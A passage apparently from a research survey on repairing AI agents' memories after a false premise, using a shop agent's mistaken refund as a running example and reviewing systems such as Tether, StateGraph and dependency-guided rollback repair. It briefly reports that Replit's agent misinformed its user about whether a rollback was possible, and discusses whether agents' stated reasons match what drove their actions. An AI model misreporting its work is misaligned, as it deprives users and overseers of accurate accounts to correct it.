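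The researchers also ran part of the test that PACMI lacked, by deleting some of Tether's links at random. If a program misses each link with probability p, a chain of d links has a gap with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵈ. Missing 5% of links therefore breaks about 14% of chains that are three links long. In the experiment, most chains were shorter:

| Links deleted | Failing objects published |
|---|---|
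| 5% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 10.5% |
| 20% | 21.2% |

False links did much less damage, because they only made the agent check more often. So if a shop has to choose, it should probably record too many links rather than too few, as long as a link triggers a check and not an automatic reversal.

### When the reason and the conclusion arrive separately

In the main test, the user always stated what an object rested on in the same message that asked for the check. Real conversations are less tidy. In a smaller set of 20 histories, the user sometimes stated it in a separate session:

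| When the user stated what the object rested on | Links recorded | Failing objects published with Tether | Without links |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the session with the check | 100% | 0.6% | 57.5% |
| In an earlier session | 84% | 9.4% | 58.9% |
| In a later session | 66% | 22.1% | 62.5% |

When the relation came before the verdict, the model recorded all 274 links for which it had retrieved the relevant fact and none of the 52 for which it hadn't. When the relation came later, the model had to add it to the old verdict, but often stored it as a separate fact instead, even with the verdict in view. Better instructions might fix this, because the prompt asked the model to update a verdict only when the verdict's standing changed.

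Wang and colleagues conclude that when links are incomplete, an agent that must avoid even one bad publication should still check everything. Tether was still far safer than the memory without links. It published 1 of 370 failing objects when the whole chain was present, and 40 of 81 when a link was missing.

Another test replayed 24 real security advisories for software written in Go. When the user forwarded the advisory and asked for another check, the agent without links published 62% of the affected objects, while the agent with Tether published none. When the user only mentioned the advisory in passing, the model seldom recorded which versions had failed. The agent with Tether still published none of the objects that depended on those versions, but only because Tether treats any version that has a successor as untrusted. With that rule switched off, it published 54%.

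He and colleagues found a similar contrast between tidy and untidy text. On a benchmark of numbered facts, GPT-4o built almost the same map from the raw text as the program built from the benchmark's own structured data. They also wrote a conversation in which three engineers debug a system failure and change their minds as they go. For each turn, a model had to identify what the speaker was doing, such as reporting an observation, proposing a cause or withdrawing one. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4, got the full answer right 63% of the time. At the four turns where the engineers' view of the problem shifted most, no model scored above 50%. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones would probably do better.

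Every dependency in FALLOUT appears in the text. Wang and colleagues say that they didn't test dependencies a model would have to infer, and those are the hardest kind. The dependencies also concern objects in the world, such as a library and its key, rather than the agent's own reasons for acting. If the shop's agent writes "parcel 17 is lost, so I'll refund the customer", a system like Tether could probably store the link. If the agent sends the refund without giving a reason, there may be no stated link to copy.

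### StateGraph: working out the links from the history

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not*, try to recover links that nobody stated. Comparing every pair of memories would take too many model calls, so their system, StateGraph, first looks for likely pairs. Two memories become a candidate if

- they concern the same person, event or task;
- the agent inferred one from the other in an earlier turn;
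- a tool used one and produced the other;
- the agent committed to a plan on the strength of one of them;
- they apply to the same limited period; or
- the text contains a phrase such as "because" or "so we can".

StateGraph then uses a model to judge which memory in the pair might depend on the other, and whether it would still hold if the other were no longer valid and all the remaining evidence stayed the same. If it wouldn't, the link is *strict*. If the other memory contributes but the dependent one might still hold without it, the link is *weak*. If the other memory makes no difference, the two are only related, and StateGraph discards the pair.

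Without P, the agent in the shop would no longer believe that the customer is owed a refund, so the link from P to that belief is strict. The link from P to the move of 40 orders is weak, provided the carrier's notice is in the model's context when the question is posed.

One of the researchers' test cases is close to this example. A shop has addressed an order to 12 Elm Street, printed a label from that address, estimated a Thursday arrival from the label's route and queued an email about the arrival. The sender has also asked for a gift note. The shop then learns that the parcel should go to 88 Oak Avenue. StateGraph found all three dependencies and marked the label, the estimate and the email as out of date, but not the gift note.

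The full benchmark, StateChangeBench, has 50 cases, all written by the researchers. They compared StateGraph with their own version of CUPMem (the memory system from the STALE study) and with a model that received the whole history. The F1 scores below combine the share of affected memories that a system withdrew with the share of its withdrawals that were correct. Depth is the number of links between the changed fact and the furthest affected memory.

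| Depth | Cases | Whole history | CUPMem | StateGraph | StateGraph's lead over CUPMem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 72.5 | 75.8 | 82.7 | 6.9 points |
| 2 | 15 | 57.8 | 62.9 | 79.3 | 16.4 points |
| 3 or more | 10 | 42.6 | 49.1 | 75.1 | 26.0 points |

With the counterfactual question, StateGraph withdrew 5.2% of the memories it should have kept, compared with 19.0% without it. StateGraph also used about a seventh as many tokens as CUPMem.

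It is much worse at finding the links themselves. The search for likely pairs found only 62.5% of the true links, so the counterfactual question was never applied to the rest. The scores in the table are higher partly because some of the missing links led to memories that should have stayed in place anyway. Missing more than a third of the links would be a serious problem for a shop that wants a complete list of what depended on P.

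The evidence is also limited. There are only 10 to 15 cases at each depth, and the researchers ran no significance tests and didn't record how many times they ran each system. The same model proposes the links and judges them, so it may make the same mistake twice. People also found the judgement difficult. Human annotators' agreement on the type of dependency was 0.56, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

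Most importantly for the shop, the paper reports no results on actions. In 36 of the 50 cases, a pending action depends on the outdated fact, but the researchers could no longer reconstruct the results for those actions from their records. A pending action is also easier to deal with than a refund the agent has already sent.

Yiqi Wang is first author on the Tether, StateGraph and PACMI papers and a co-author on the MemTX paper. Much of the case for tracking dependencies in agents' memories therefore comes from overlapping teams testing their own systems on their own benchmarks.

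### TRACE: looking for links only when the agent returns

*TRACE* (Xiong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also has a model propose links and then check them, but it does this later. The system handles an agent that leaves a team and returns after the others have changed the plans. A broad scan looks for events during the absence that might undermine something in the agent's memory. A model then examines each pair of event and memory and decides whether the event invalidates that memory for the current task.

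This step was the most valuable part of the system. On the STALE cases where a change to one fact affects another, TRACE scored 52.3% with the step and 26.5% without it. On a different benchmark, where the updates stated outright which fact replaced which, TRACE had no consistent advantage over simpler methods.

Waiting to process news until the agent returns saves work but appears to reduce accuracy. In a separate comparison on STALE, CUPMem, which processes each piece of news as it arrives, scored 80.6% against 58.9% for TRACE, but used four times as many tokens. TRACE's score also fell from 73.3% in the cases with the shortest absences to 43.3% in those with the longest, while its token use doubled. A shop that discovers a false premise after a month should expect the same difficulty, because there is more history to search and more that could have changed.

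### Are the stated reasons the real ones?

"The refund rested on P" can mean that the refund is justified only if P is true, or that the agent wouldn't have sent it without believing P. Tether and StateGraph record the first kind of dependence, which is what a conclusion needs in order to be justified. The shop needs to know this about the refund, because the agent's having some other, private reason for paying isn't enough to let the customer keep the 240 euros.

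The agent's actual reasons matter when nobody would think to look for a connection. Suppose that after reading about parcel 17, the agent chose an expensive courier for an unrelated customer and gave no reason. The choice might be defensible anyway, so someone who asked only whether it would be justified without the belief about parcel 17 wouldn't flag it. But the shop would want to know if the agent chose that courier only because what it read made it distrust the usual carrier.

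A model's written reasoning may not always reveal what its actions depended on. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) cites earlier findings that this reasoning need not reflect the computations behind the final answer. But its own experiments show that the reasoning still matters. Editing it strongly changed which action the model preferred, while targeted edits to the model's internal representations had much less effect.

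Mouseli and Moayedi found the same dependence on written reasoning in their task with locked files. They gave reasoning written for a history in which one file's lock was different to a model whose own history contradicted it, and the model followed that reasoning. This suggests that the text can determine the action, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to extract links from written reasoning.

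How much an agent's action depends on the argument in front of it varies by model. *Agentic Critical Training* (2026) describes a test on 400 choices between two actions in a simulated household. When the researchers inserted a plausible but wrong argument for the worse action, the original model followed it in 81.75% of cases. After training in judging actions, the model followed it in 28.25%. The trained model is safer, but its action evidently depended on more than that argument, so a record that linked the action only to the argument would be incomplete.

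Asking the agent afterwards what its action depended on is less promising. When Mouseli and Moayedi had two models act without reasoning first, a model's answer to "Is this file locked?" and its choice of command depended on different parts of the prompt, so the answer was a limited guide to why the model had acted. Both models were small, but Replit's agent misinformed its user about something simpler, whether a rollback was possible.

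A harness can avoid some of this by requiring the agent to give its reason before it acts. The shop could require the agent to state in every refund request the belief it rests on and the page that supports it, and reject requests that omit either. The answer might still be dishonest or incomplete, but the agent would give it while the page is in view, and the harness could check its own log to confirm that the agent had opened the page.

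### An experiment that would settle it

To test whether recorded links match what actions depend on, researchers could remove a premise, rerun the agent and check whether the actions that change are the ones each method had linked to that premise. None of these studies does this with a realistic agent.

Mouseli and Moayedi came closest to testing whether a stored link shows what an action depended on. They made two copies of a saved history that differed in a single event, and compared the model's next command in each. On a scale where 1 means that the command always follows the change and 0 means no overall response, Qwen3-8B scored 0.07 when it acted directly and 0.33 when it reasoned first. A link that correctly showed the command should depend on that event would therefore often have been wrong about whether it did. However, the study compared the commands with the true state of the files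 and had no stored links to test.

*Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) uses a similar method to explain failures. It compares a failed run with a run of the same task without memory, finds the first turn where the two diverge in a way that leads to the failure, and traces that turn to a particular memory or to none. Removing the entire memory can show that something in it mattered, but a single pair of runs may also differ by chance.

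The shop's version would need many repeats of Monday, with an imitation payment service so that no money moves. The results might look like these invented ones, out of 20 runs each:

| Action | Nothing removed | P removed | Carrier's notice removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2: refund the customer | 19 | 0 | 19 | 0 |
| A5: move the 40 orders | 20 | 19 | 18 | 1 |
| A6: correct the other address | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

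The refund clearly depends on P. The 40 orders were moved for two independent reasons, the case Doyle raised against Gärdenfors, so removing one premise at a time isn't enough to show what the move depended on. Testing every combination of n premises would take 2ⁿ sets of runs, but testing single premises and pairs would probably cover most cases.

Changing one action may change every later action, so it would be better to replay the original history up to each action and ask the agent only for the next step, as Mouseli and Moayedi did. The researchers would also have to remove every copy of the premise. If they corrected the carrier's page but left the agent's note that parcel 17 was lost, the agent might send the refund anyway, making it look as if the page had never mattered.

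*Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) suggests a stricter way to score the results. Each of its interventions has a known target answer, so it can test whether the model switches to that answer, not just whether it does worse. In the shop, researchers could change the page to show that the parcel was waiting at a depot for collection. An agent that relied on the page should tell the customer where to collect it. If the agent just stopped sending refunds, the altered page might only have confused it.

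## How much should be withdrawn when a premise fails?

Even with a complete list of the beliefs and actions linked to P, the shop has to decide how many of them to withdraw. There are three main options:

- Withdraw everything that came after P, as a rollback does.
- Withdraw everything that the links from P lead to.
- Withdraw only what has no other support.

If the agent corrected the other customer's address after misreading the carrier's page, the first option undoes all six actions. The second undoes A1 to A5, and the third undoes A1 to A4. The third gives the best result here, but only if the shop has recorded every link and correctly judged what the carrier's notice supports. The first two options depend less on the accuracy of those records and that judgment.

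### What each kind of error costs

*The Value of Memory in Language Agents* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) calculates the loss from withdrawing too much in a small example. One project may have a finished implementation, a second has an audit receipt, and a third can release a product only if both are in order. The receipt then turns out to be invalid. An agent that corrects only the receipt gets the whole plan right. An agent that resets both projects also stops the release, but half the time it repeats an implementation that was already finished. This adds an average loss of 1/8, on a scale where getting every decision wrong is a loss of 1.

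They also describe a real case from one person's software and research projects. An agent revised its memory to help with one project and dropped the status of another project's report, so the next agent treated that status as unknown. When the researchers put the old paragraph back, the memory still fitted its size limit, so there had been room for both.

Withdrawing too little lets a false belief go on causing damage. *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (2026) compares rules for what a group of agents may write to a common memory. The agents could challenge or replace entries in every round, but none of the rules withdrew an entry, so all 1,695 false beliefs that got in stayed there. In all but two episodes, the first false belief got in during round one or two.

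An agent that keeps a false belief can undo the repair. *Replicating Belief, Not Bits* (He and Yu, 2026) gives the example of an agent that wrongly concludes that a database has crashed and shuts it down. If someone restores the database but leaves the belief in the agent's memory, the agent will shut it down again.

### Dependency-guided rollback repair

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions*, developed the most detailed version of the third option, which they call dependency-guided rollback repair. In one of their examples, a customer asks about the refund window for an order. The agent's notes correctly gave it as 30 days, but an updated summary changed this to 45, and the agent repeated the error. Once someone has identified the faulty summary, the repair has five stages:

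1. *Build the graph.* A program links user messages, the agent's steps and its memories, using the identifiers that the harness stored with each step. It doesn't ask a model to guess any links.
2. *Trace what is affected.* The program finds the step that produced the faulty memory and follows the links forward. Coming later isn't enough to count as affected. In the example, it reaches 21 items, including four claims, four answers and five memories.
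3. *Check independent support.* The program keeps an affected item if it also rests on an unaffected source. Four of the memories pass this check.
4. *Plan.* The program deletes the faulty memory and marks unsupported steps as invalid. It puts an unsupported derived memory in quarantine only if that memory still contains a detail, such as a number or date, that came from the faulty one. It then selects the invalid steps that could have influenced the final answer.
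5. *Replay selectively.* The agent repeats the selected steps in their original order, using the repaired memory, and writes a new answer. Here it writes a new summary and gives the window as 30 days.

The method repairs only the agent's memory and its record of the run. It can't take back a payment, and repeating a step with outside effects requires a tool that can reset or compensate for those effects.

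### A support test that one source can pass

The check in stage 3 is a short formula. Let F be the faulty memories, A₀ everything the trace reached, U the user's messages and S(v) the sources that step v cites. Then

supported(v) ⇔ there is a source p in S(v) such that p ∉ F ∪ A₀ and p ∉ U.

User messages don't count as support because they prompt a step without independently confirming it. Affected items can't support each other either, which prevents the circular reasoning that Doyle's system also had to avoid.

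The test gives the right answer for A5. The belief that this carrier loses parcels is in A₀, but the carrier's notice isn't, so the program leaves the 40 orders where they are.

However, the program keeps a step if even one unaffected source supports part of it. Wang and colleagues give the example of a plan that sets both a destination and a budget. The program keeps the whole plan if one unaffected source supports the destination, even if nothing supports the budget any more. Similarly, if the carrier's notice covered only 30 of the 40 orders, the program would still leave all 40 where they are.

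The refund is a worse case. The agent's plan to pay 240 euros would probably cite both P and the database entry for the order's price. The entry is accurate and doesn't depend on P, so the refund passes the test and the shop doesn't ask for its money back. A list of sources doesn't show whether one of them is enough on its own, as Doyle's justifications and StateGraph's strict and weak links do.

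He and Yu propose a stricter test. Their system first withdraws everything that depended on the failed premise. If a withdrawn belief has at least one surviving source, a model then tries to derive it again from those sources alone. The refund would stay withdrawn because an order's price is no reason to refund it, but the notice would be enough to restore the decision about the 40 orders. The test needs a model call for each partly supported belief. He and Yu have tried their system only in a simulation, which they say isn't experimental validation.

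### What the experiment found

Wang and colleagues built 150 cases in which an assistant for shopping, travel or customer support gives a wrong answer because of a faulty memory. The memory had one of four faults: a wrong value, an outdated value, a fact about another user, or a distorted summary. They identified the faulty memories for every method.

A case counted as *recovered* if the new answer contained all the right facts and none of the false ones. The researchers then loaded the repaired memory into a fresh agent and repeated the last question. If a recovered case now failed, the error had *recurred*. All the results below are from single runs with GPT-4o, an older model. The counts in the fourth column follow from the percentages in the two columns before it.

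| Method | Recovered | Recurred | Right both times, out of 150 | Steps repeated | Model calls per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erase all memory | 40.7% | 19.7% | 49 | 6.1% | 4.0 |
| Repeat from the most suspicious step, without cleaning the memory | 60.7% | 34.1% | 60 | 9.1% | 4.7 |
| Let a model plan the repair | 77.3% | 12.1% | 102 | 21.7% | 9.8 |
| Dependency-guided repair | 85.3% | 26.6% | 94 | 12.3% | 5.7 |
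| The same, without the support check | 88.0% | 26.5% | 97 | 15.4% | 6.5 |
| The same, repeating every step it can | 84.0% | 7.1% | 117 | 75.5% | 24.0 |

Dependency-guided repair corrected the most answers of any complete method and used 41.8% fewer model calls than model-planned repair. But more of its corrections failed the second time, so it produced fewer lasting repairs. On these numbers, it might suit a shop that only has to answer one customer, but probably not one that will use the same memory next month.

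The researchers also adapted 50 cases from LongMemEval-V2, a benchmark of long agent histories. Most contained several false memories that agreed with each other. In one, a stored copy of a page, a stored statement drawn from it and a stored short answer all gave the same wrong label for a button. Dependency-guided repair recovered 68.0% of the cases, and only 5.9% of those failed again. Repeating the work from the most suspicious step recovered 54.0%, and repairs planned by a model recovered 26.0%.

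### Why the narrower repair left more of the error behind

The support test was lenient. Of the 143 derived memories that the program checked in the 150 cases, 141 passed, and it quarantined none. But removing the test hardly changed the recurrence rate, whereas repeating more steps cut it from 26.6% to 7.1%. How much to withdraw and how much to redo are therefore separate choices, and the second mattered far more here.

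The kind of fault matters too. By the reported rates, 25 of the 34 recurrences came from old values that should have been replaced. For example, a traveller switches from economy to business class, but the update fails and the memory still lists economy. Deleting the old note removes the wrong preference without supplying the right one. During the repair, the agent can probably still find the new preference in the conversation. The fresh agent has only the saved memory, so it fails unless the repair also repeated the step that should have saved the new preference. Selective replay can skip that step because it repeats only the steps required for the current answer.

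P is more like a wrong value, since it was never true. Dependency-guided repair recovered 81.0% of those cases, and none recurred.

The disadvantage may also be specific to GPT-4o. With Gemini-3.6-Flash, dependency-guided repair recovered 73.3% of cases and model-planned repair recovered 74.0%, with recurrence rates of 9.1% and 10.8% respectively. With Qwen3.6-27B, dependency-guided repair did better on both measures, recovering 66.0% of cases compared with 61.3%, with a recurrence rate of 6.1% compared with 19.6%.

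None of these tests required the method to detect a false memory or recover a payment. As with Tether and StateGraph, the method's own developers, again led by Yiqi Wang, did most of the testing.

### Three other ways to draw the line

*MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) takes the second option at first. The system takes every memory derived from the failed one out of use, then tries to rebuild some of them from what is still valid. A rebuilt memory returns only after it has passed its checks and any other memories it needs have returned too. MemTX treats summaries similarly.

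Rebuilding everything can take a lot of resources, so MemoRepair gives each memory i a value wᵢ and a repair cost cᵢ. It selects the set with the largest total of wᵢ − λcᵢ, where λ sets how much repair cost matters, and never selects a memory without the others it needs. On corrections in a tool-use benchmark, this restored 45.1% of the memories that could in principle be rebuilt. Trying to rebuild them all restored 48.8% at 1.75 times the repair cost. Both approaches left more than half of these memories unrestored, so withdrawing first and rebuilding later can lose a lot of valid work.

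Broad withdrawal also doesn't make up for missing links. When the researchers deleted 1% of the links, 17.7% of the affected memories stayed in use, and when they deleted 5%, 61.8% did. This is the best argument for withdrawing everything that came later, which needs no links. In the Tether tests, discarding every old verdict was just as safe as following links but needed more checks.

*CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) treats every later step as affected. The system replaces one step of a failed run with a corrected version and repeats everything after it. It tries up to three corrections for each step, and if one makes the run succeed, it labels that step responsible for the failure. It repaired 555 of 1,299 failed runs, or 42.7%.

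That figure is probably too high for ordinary use. The prompts that asked for corrections included the right answer, with an instruction not to use it directly. Leaving the answer out reduced performance by 21 percentage points on a set of hard web-search questions and by 6 points on medical browsing. On those tasks, a model judged whether the changed run would have succeeded, and the agent didn't actually rerun the task. The shop also couldn't safely rerun Monday's actions with its real payment service.

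*DEEPREWIND* (Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues, 2026) is about agents that search the web and write reports. When new evidence contradicts a conclusion, DeepRewind withdraws the conclusion and any reasons that served only that conclusion. It keeps findings with other support and marks dependent plans and draft passages as stale. These steps take no model calls, but the agent still has to redo the stale work. DeepRewind also tries to stop the agent from accepting risky conclusions, which helped more than withdrawal did. With GPT-4o on one benchmark, the agent's reports contained 16.2% of the expected findings without DeepRewind, 17.8% with withdrawal alone, 19.0% with prevention alone and 19.6% with both.

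| System | What it withdraws | What it does again | What would happen to A5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency-guided repair | Affected items without an unaffected source | Steps that could change the final answer | It stands |
| DeepRewind | The failed conclusion and reasons that served only that conclusion | Nothing automatically | It stands, if the agent recorded the notice as separate support |
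| MemoRepair | Every memory derived from the failed one | The rebuilding that seems worth its cost | The decision leaves memory and may return |
| CausalFlow | The faulty step and everything after it | Everything after the faulty step | The agent decides again |

### Who may declare a premise false?

All four systems do harm if they act on a false retraction. Suppose parcel 17 is lost and the depot scan belongs to another parcel. If the shop trusts the scan, it takes 240 euros from a customer who has received nothing, cancels the replacement and emails them that the parcel is on its way. A broader withdrawal would do more harm.

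Wang and colleagues let whoever identifies the faulty memories decide how much to withdraw. Their program deletes every memory identified as faulty. It stores a trust score for each memory but doesn't use the scores.

Before TRACE accepts a retraction, its model checks the original observations and their order in time. Xiong and colleagues point out that new information doesn't invalidate an earlier conclusion just because both concern the same topic. A confirmed change of destination can invalidate a recommendation made for the old one, but a later conversation about trains doesn't invalidate a travel plan.

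Abaskohi and colleagues use numbers instead. Each piece of evidence counts for the reliability of its source multiplied by how strongly it bears on the claim, both between 0 and 1. The system's belief in a claim is

belief = σ(b + support − contradiction),

where σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1, b is a starting value, and the other two terms are totals over the evidence. DeepRewind withdraws a conclusion only if belief falls below 0.5 and at least one contradicting item has a reliability of 0.75 or more and a strength of 0.6 or more.

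This rule could fail in the shop. The carrier's page and the carrier's scan come from the same company, so the shop might give both a reliability of 0.95 and a strength of 0.9. Each then counts for 0.855. With b = 0, belief in P is exactly 0.5, and P stands. This happens because the agent's misreading gets the reliability of the page it misread. Rating the agent's reading separately or opening the page again would help.

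He and Yu rank contradictory beliefs by confidence and time, and don't let a belief with much lower confidence replace one that has passed certification. If their system can't resolve a conflict within a fixed number of steps, it stops the agent and alerts a human operator. The agent was sure of P on Monday, so confidence would be a poor guide then. The people involved may also be biased, since a customer who wants a refund has a reason to say the parcel is lost and a carrier facing a claim has a reason to deny it.

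The shop doesn't need the same level of proof for every repair. Let r be the probability that an action was unjustified, k the cost of wrongly leaving it in place and w the cost of wrongly reversing it. Reversing it is worthwhile when

r·k > (1 − r)·w.

If leaving a mistaken refund in place costs the shop 240 euros and wrongly taking one back costs 1,000 euros in lost business, the shop should be more than 81% sure the refund was a mistake before taking it back. It needs much less evidence to stop using P in new decisions, because that only means checking the carrier's page again. It should also keep the withdrawn belief on file, as DeepRewind does, in case the retraction turns out to be wrong.

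### A test that would settle the right breadth

Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) surveyed 683 papers in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* and found little evidence about repairing what an agent has derived from a bad memory, or about what happens once the agent resumes learning. They argue that one success is enough to demonstrate an attack, but a recovery has to hold wherever the bad information could become active again. Lin and colleagues suggest measuring how well a repair fixes the task at hand, how much it harms other tasks, and what resources it takes.

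A useful experiment would vary withdrawal and replay independently, giving an agent the same false premise many times and combining each of the three withdrawal options with different amounts of replay. Researchers would count the wrong effects left in place and the right ones undone, then let the agent work for several simulated weeks to see whether the error returned. In some trials, the premise should be true, so that retracting it is the error. They should also delete a few per cent of the links, since the narrower withdrawal options depend most on having them all.

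## What should the agent's history say about the mistake?

The shop's agent will have a record of Monday when it resumes work on Tuesday, however much the shop withdraws. Someone has to decide how much of it the agent should see.

Some developers would delete the error from the agent's history, because language models tend to repeat mistakes in their context. Others would keep it, because the refund and the email still exist and the record may be the agent's best evidence of them. Ji (2025), in *Context Engineering for AI Agents*, favors keeping it: "Erasing failure removes evidence." In Ji's experience building Manus, an agent product, leaving failed actions in the context made the agent less likely to repeat them. But Ji also warns that models imitate patterns in their context. For example, an agent reviewing 20 CVs may keep repeating an action just because it has done it before.

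### Evidence for cleaning the record

The best-known evidence for cleaning the history comes from Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word. At each turn they named a word, and the model had to add its number to a running total. They invented histories in which a chosen share of the earlier totals were wrong. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100, even though it was scored only on the new addition and not on the total it started from. Very large models, which were almost perfect after an error-free history, also got worse.

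The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Many agents now reason before they act, so the finding is a weaker argument for cleaning the history than it once was. Hiding older turns also helped the models that didn't reason, but only because the task needed only the latest total.

In *Feedback That Backfires*, Gumaan (2026) studied why models repeat failed tool calls. In six small models choosing among four possible calls, recording a failed call and its error message raised the probability of that call from 0.06 to 0.54. Most of the increase came from having the text of the call in context, regardless of the reply. Replacing the call with a short description of the failure removed 76% of the effect, but an instruction not to repeat the call didn't help. Deleting the failure and trying again was the worst option, because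 it returned the model to the situation that had produced the error. The largest model had only 1.7 billion parameters, and the effect was weaker in larger models of the same family.

Yang (2026), in *Why Retrying Fails*, argues on mathematical grounds that developers should always clear the context before a retry. If the first attempt succeeds with probability p₀ and each later one with a lower probability p₁, the chance of success within three attempts is

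1 − (1 − p₀)(1 − p₁)².

One company's coding agent solved 76.1% of its tasks at the first attempt and 81.2% within three. The formula fits these results if p₁, the success rate of each retry, is only 11.3%, which Yang attributes to the failed attempts left in the context. But the formula was bound to fit, because it had one unknown and one number to match. The retry rate could also be low because the tasks left after a first failure are harder than average. Yang reports that another agent, which started afresh each time, solved 49.5% of its tasks within five attempts, although it should have solved 86.7% if the attempts were independent.

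Old records can also mislead an agent even when they contain no mistakes. *Less Context, Better Agents* (2026) describes an agent that filled in expense forms and did better when it saw only its last five tool calls. The paper suggests that earlier tool replies described versions of the form that no longer existed.

### Evidence for keeping it

*When to Forget* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested deletion on tasks in which an agent fills the slots of a plan. In one task, the researchers kept, summarised or deleted a record of six failed checks. At step 15, the agent succeeded in all five runs with the full record, but failed in all five with the summary and all five with no record. By step 27, the summary worked as well as the full record and used fewer tokens, but without any record the agent needed 12 steps to recover instead of two. Across many tasks, always deleting such records cut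 one small model's success rate from 96.3% to 73.0%. The researchers used only tasks that the agent had already solved with its full history, which biases the results towards keeping it.

Coding agents can often make up for deleted records by looking things up again. *The Hidden Costs of Forgetting* (Vallecillos-Ruiz, Bouzenia and colleagues, 2026) analysed 9,400 runs. When old material was deleted after a two-turn delay, the number of solved tasks fell significantly in only 5 of 42 comparisons, but the agents often fetched the deleted material again. Deletion didn't save money in any of the 42 comparisons once the researchers accounted for the discount that model providers give on text they have already processed. Changing an old message loses the discount on everything after it, while adding a note at the end doesn't.

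Clearing an agent's history does little good if its faulty work is still in place. In *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer*, Jain and Vedam (2026) discarded a coding agent's conversation after repeated formatting errors but kept its edited files. The agent solved none of 20 attempts, compared with one of 20 without the reset, and cost 57% more. One solved attempt is too small a difference to show that the reset made the agent less successful, but the reset didn't rescue it.

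### One wrong value, four histories

Pakhomov and colleagues at Salesforce directly tested what happens when an agent's history disagrees with the actual state of the world, which none of these experiments shows. They took 319 half-finished planning tasks in which an agent had set a wrong value, and asked GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 to continue each one for up to 24 steps. The wrong value was still in place every time, and only the history differed. They measured recovery as the share of the next two or three unfinished slots that held the right value at the end.

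| History | What the model saw | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Original | The call that set the wrong value, and its confirmation | 50% |
| Original with a neutral note | The same, plus a message of matching length with no information | 51% |
| Original with a truthful note | The same, plus a message that identified the error, gave the right value and warned that the wrong one was still in place | 66% |
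| Rewritten | A call that set the right value, and a matching confirmation | 44% |

The truthful note raised recovery by 15.2 percentage points over the neutral one (95% interval 12.5 to 18.0). Rewriting the history lowered recovery by 6.4 points compared with leaving it alone (interval 4.0 to 8.9). Both models showed the same pattern.

The rewritten history also contained the right value, so a model that only copied what it saw should have done better with it than with the original. The models may have treated the record as a list of finished work and not gone back to a slot that it listed as done. That would explain only part of the loss, because about two-thirds of it was in other slots. Pakhomov and colleagues have no explanation for that part.

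The note helped mostly by supplying the correct value. In a separate set of runs, a note that identified the error without giving the correct value had no detectable effect. The correct value alone raised recovery by 11.7 points over the original history, and the full note raised it by 16.5. A developer who knows only that something went wrong can therefore expect much less from a note.

The truthful note and the rewritten action differed in other ways besides truthfulness. The note came at the end, as a message from the user, and made clear that work remained. The rewritten action appeared in the middle as the agent's own, hid the error and implied that the work was finished. The apparent source could matter a great deal. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2026) presented models with the same false statement either as their own thought or as coming from elsewhere. Their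 correction rate was 23 to 93 points higher when the statement was presented as coming from elsewhere, and the increase was significant in 10 of 12 settings.

### True and false receipts

The second experiment used AppWorld, a set of simulated everyday applications with a shared database. Pakhomov and colleagues stopped each task just after the agent had written something to the database. They then varied two things independently: whether the receipt (the reply to that write) reported success or failure, and whether the database contained the change. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 continued from there, in 1,040 runs across 65 families of tasks. These are the shares of tasks completed:

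| | Change absent | Change present |
|---|---|---|
| Receipt reports success | 28% | 49% |
| Receipt reports failure | 45% | 38% |

The models did about equally well in the two cases where the receipt was true. A false report of success lowered performance by 17 points, presumably because the models often didn't redo missing work. A false report of failure lowered it by 10 points, and the models sometimes did the work twice, which for the shop could mean issuing a second refund. In tasks where the write had added a row, Claude Sonnet 5 added an identical second row in 51% of runs after the false failure receipt, compared with 4% after the true success receipt.

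Six more models continued from the same points. The table shows how many percentage points a success receipt added to each model's success rate, compared with a failure receipt:

| Model | Change absent | Change present |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | −26.2 | +13.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −7.7 | +7.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −43.9 | +16.2 |
| Grok 4.6 | −28.6 | +15.1 |
| GPT-4o | −41.5 | +18.5 |
| GPT-5 mini | −14.6 | +9.2 |
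| GPT-5 | −10.0 | +5.4 |
| GPT-4o mini | +1.5 | +3.1 |

The difference between the two columns was statistically significant for six of the eight models at the researchers' chosen 97.5% level, and also for GPT-5 at 95%. GPT-4o mini repeated the write in more than half its runs whatever the receipt reported, so it may have been ignoring receipts. The table can't be used to rank the models by how easily a receipt misleads them, because their overall success rates differed too much.

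Reasoning doesn't seem to protect a model here as it did in the addition task. GPT-5.5 reasoned before acting in this experiment and still lost 26 points when given a false success receipt. This is probably because reasoning can keep a model from imitating an error, but the model can't tell from a false receipt that a change is missing without checking the database.

The receipts also differed in content. The failure receipt stated that "no application data was changed", while the success receipt was the application's ordinary confirmation, sometimes with an identifier. The failure receipt's explicit wording may therefore have caused some of the duplicate rows.

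Pakhomov and colleagues got a less clear answer when they asked the same question on the planning tasks. They again compared original and rewritten histories, but in some runs they also corrected the wrong value so that the rewritten history matched the plan. Even with the value corrected, rewriting the history lowered GPT-5.5's recovery by 5.5 points, about as much as when the value was wrong, and that of a third model, GPT-5.6 Sol, by 7.5 points. Only Claude Sonnet 5 clearly did better when the history and the plan agreed. Something about the rewriting itself may therefore hurt some models, even when the rewritten history is true.

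### The note for Tuesday

Monday's refund is different from the failed calls in Gumaan's tests. A failed call has usually changed nothing, so a harness can replace it with a description and lose little. The refund went through, so the shop should keep Monday's record, including the receipt, and add a note like this one at the end:

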